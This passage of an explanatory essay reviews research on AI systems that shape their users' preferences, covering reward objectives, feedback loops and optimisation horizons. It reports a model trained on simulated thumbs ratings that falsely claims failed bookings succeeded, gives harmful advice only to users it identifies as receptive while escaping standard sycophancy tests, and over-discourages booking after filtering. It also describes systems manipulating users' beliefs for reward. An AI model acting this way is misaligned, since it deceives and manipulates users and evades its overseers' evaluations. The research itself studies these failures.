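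Wei and colleagues prove that enough fixed reference data in every round leads to the same outcome wherever the system starts. In the example, if a fixed, even mix of A and B made up 60 per cent of the training data, the shares would return to half each. A fixed reference makes the outcome predictable but not necessarily right, because a different mix would lead to a different outcome. Whoever chooses the reference data therefore also influences what users come to like.

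Wei and colleagues assume the rule for how tastes change, but they support it with earlier research, including an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions on the topic.

### Eight candidate objectives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks which of a person's judgments an AI system should satisfy when it can change them. In the main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he rates exposure at −100 and doing nothing at 10. After one exposure he becomes a believer and rates further exposure at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's judgment at the time, three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and three steps of doing nothing earn 30, so the best policy under this objective is to convert him.

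Using Bob's original judgment throughout would prevent this. But if Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the same rule would keep him a believer even if he later began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Judgment that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's judgment at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
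| Final reward | The judgment at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | The judgment at the start | Can prevent a person from changing their mind |
| Natural shifts | The judgments the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping people improve on these, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current judgment, with no influence on how it develops | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
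| Myopic reward | The current judgment of the next step only | Allows influence that works in one step, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One judgment chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and satisfying it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every judgment the person could come to hold; none may rate the system worse than inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

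Retraining on current thumbs ratings is closest to real-time reward, and keeping a fixed standard is closest to initial reward. Initial reward has a clear weakness for the user who has learned to spot errors, because the system would keep applying a judgment that the user has rejected for good reason.

Another example from the paper shows how real-time reward can go wrong when a person becomes more lenient. Before any influence, the person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Afterwards, the ratings are 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction both before and after, yet three steps of influence score higher than three steps of inaction (0 + 20 + 20 = 40, compared with 15) only because the person's ratings have become more generous.

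Rewards alone don't determine which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, whose rewards are exactly the same as Bob's. She is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to urge her to exercise, but she is glad of the encouragement once she has started. Many people would object to converting Bob and approve of encouraging Diana, but any formula based only on the rewards must treat the two cases alike. A company therefore has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people manage to help one another without a complete theory of changing preferences.

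### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns when it trains on users' approval. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training, and ran repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics.

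Within a few rounds, the model learned to support harmful plans when this pleased the user, and to report that failed bookings had succeeded. In one test, only 2 per cent of users in the conversations about personal problems rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful advice while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

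The remedies were only partly successful. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up to 75 per cent of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it led the trained model to stop lying and start discouraging people from booking.

These results show that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in its judges. They are weaker evidence that it can change the judges, because most of the simulated users would have rewarded the harmful answers from the start. The advice task came closest to showing such a change, since the model's advice affected what the user did next and a pleasant experience could raise later ratings, but Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm than one or two steps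 had.

Later evidence from real users is milder. Han and colleagues write that "friendliness hacks", such as the needless farewells from Meta's chatbot, put a hard limit on how far they would optimise for hearts. They did not measure whether users' standards had changed.

### Are updates too brief to shape expectations?

A deployed model may have too little time to gain from changing its users' standards. A thumbs rating rewards one reply, usually within minutes. If that reply lowers a user's expectations and makes next month's replies look better, the higher ratings go to those later replies. Live tests are also short. Nie and colleagues tested each public version of Meta's AI characters for seven days. At the pace estimated from Arena, the acceptance standard would move by about 0.015 standard deviations in a week, which would change approval by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

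But shortening the horizon doesn't prevent all such influence, because some of it works in a single step. Clickbait can win a click now and reduce the user's trust later, and a system that counts only the next click isn't penalized for that loss. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Repeated updates can also have the same effect as long-term planning. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. The company retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions and deploys a new policy that again picks the video with the highest prediction. Each round is a step of policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, the loop approaches the policy that is best for the whole session, although the system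 never plans beyond its next choice. The loop's effective horizon is the longest period that the measured outcome covers.

How well this answers the objection depends on what the company measures. Meta tested eight public versions between July 2024 and April 2025, so any effects on users that raised their engagement within a week could have accumulated across versions. A seven-day test doesn't reward a version for effects that take months to appear, and a thumbs rating on a single reply is even more limited. Han and colleagues suggest adding signals such as retention or trust, which could discourage clickbait but would also reward slower kinds of influence.

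A product can also change its users' expectations by accident, without any reward for doing so. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure this. Participants would use either a stronger or a weaker AI on matched tasks, then all rate the same saved answers. They would repeat the ratings later to show how long any difference lasts.
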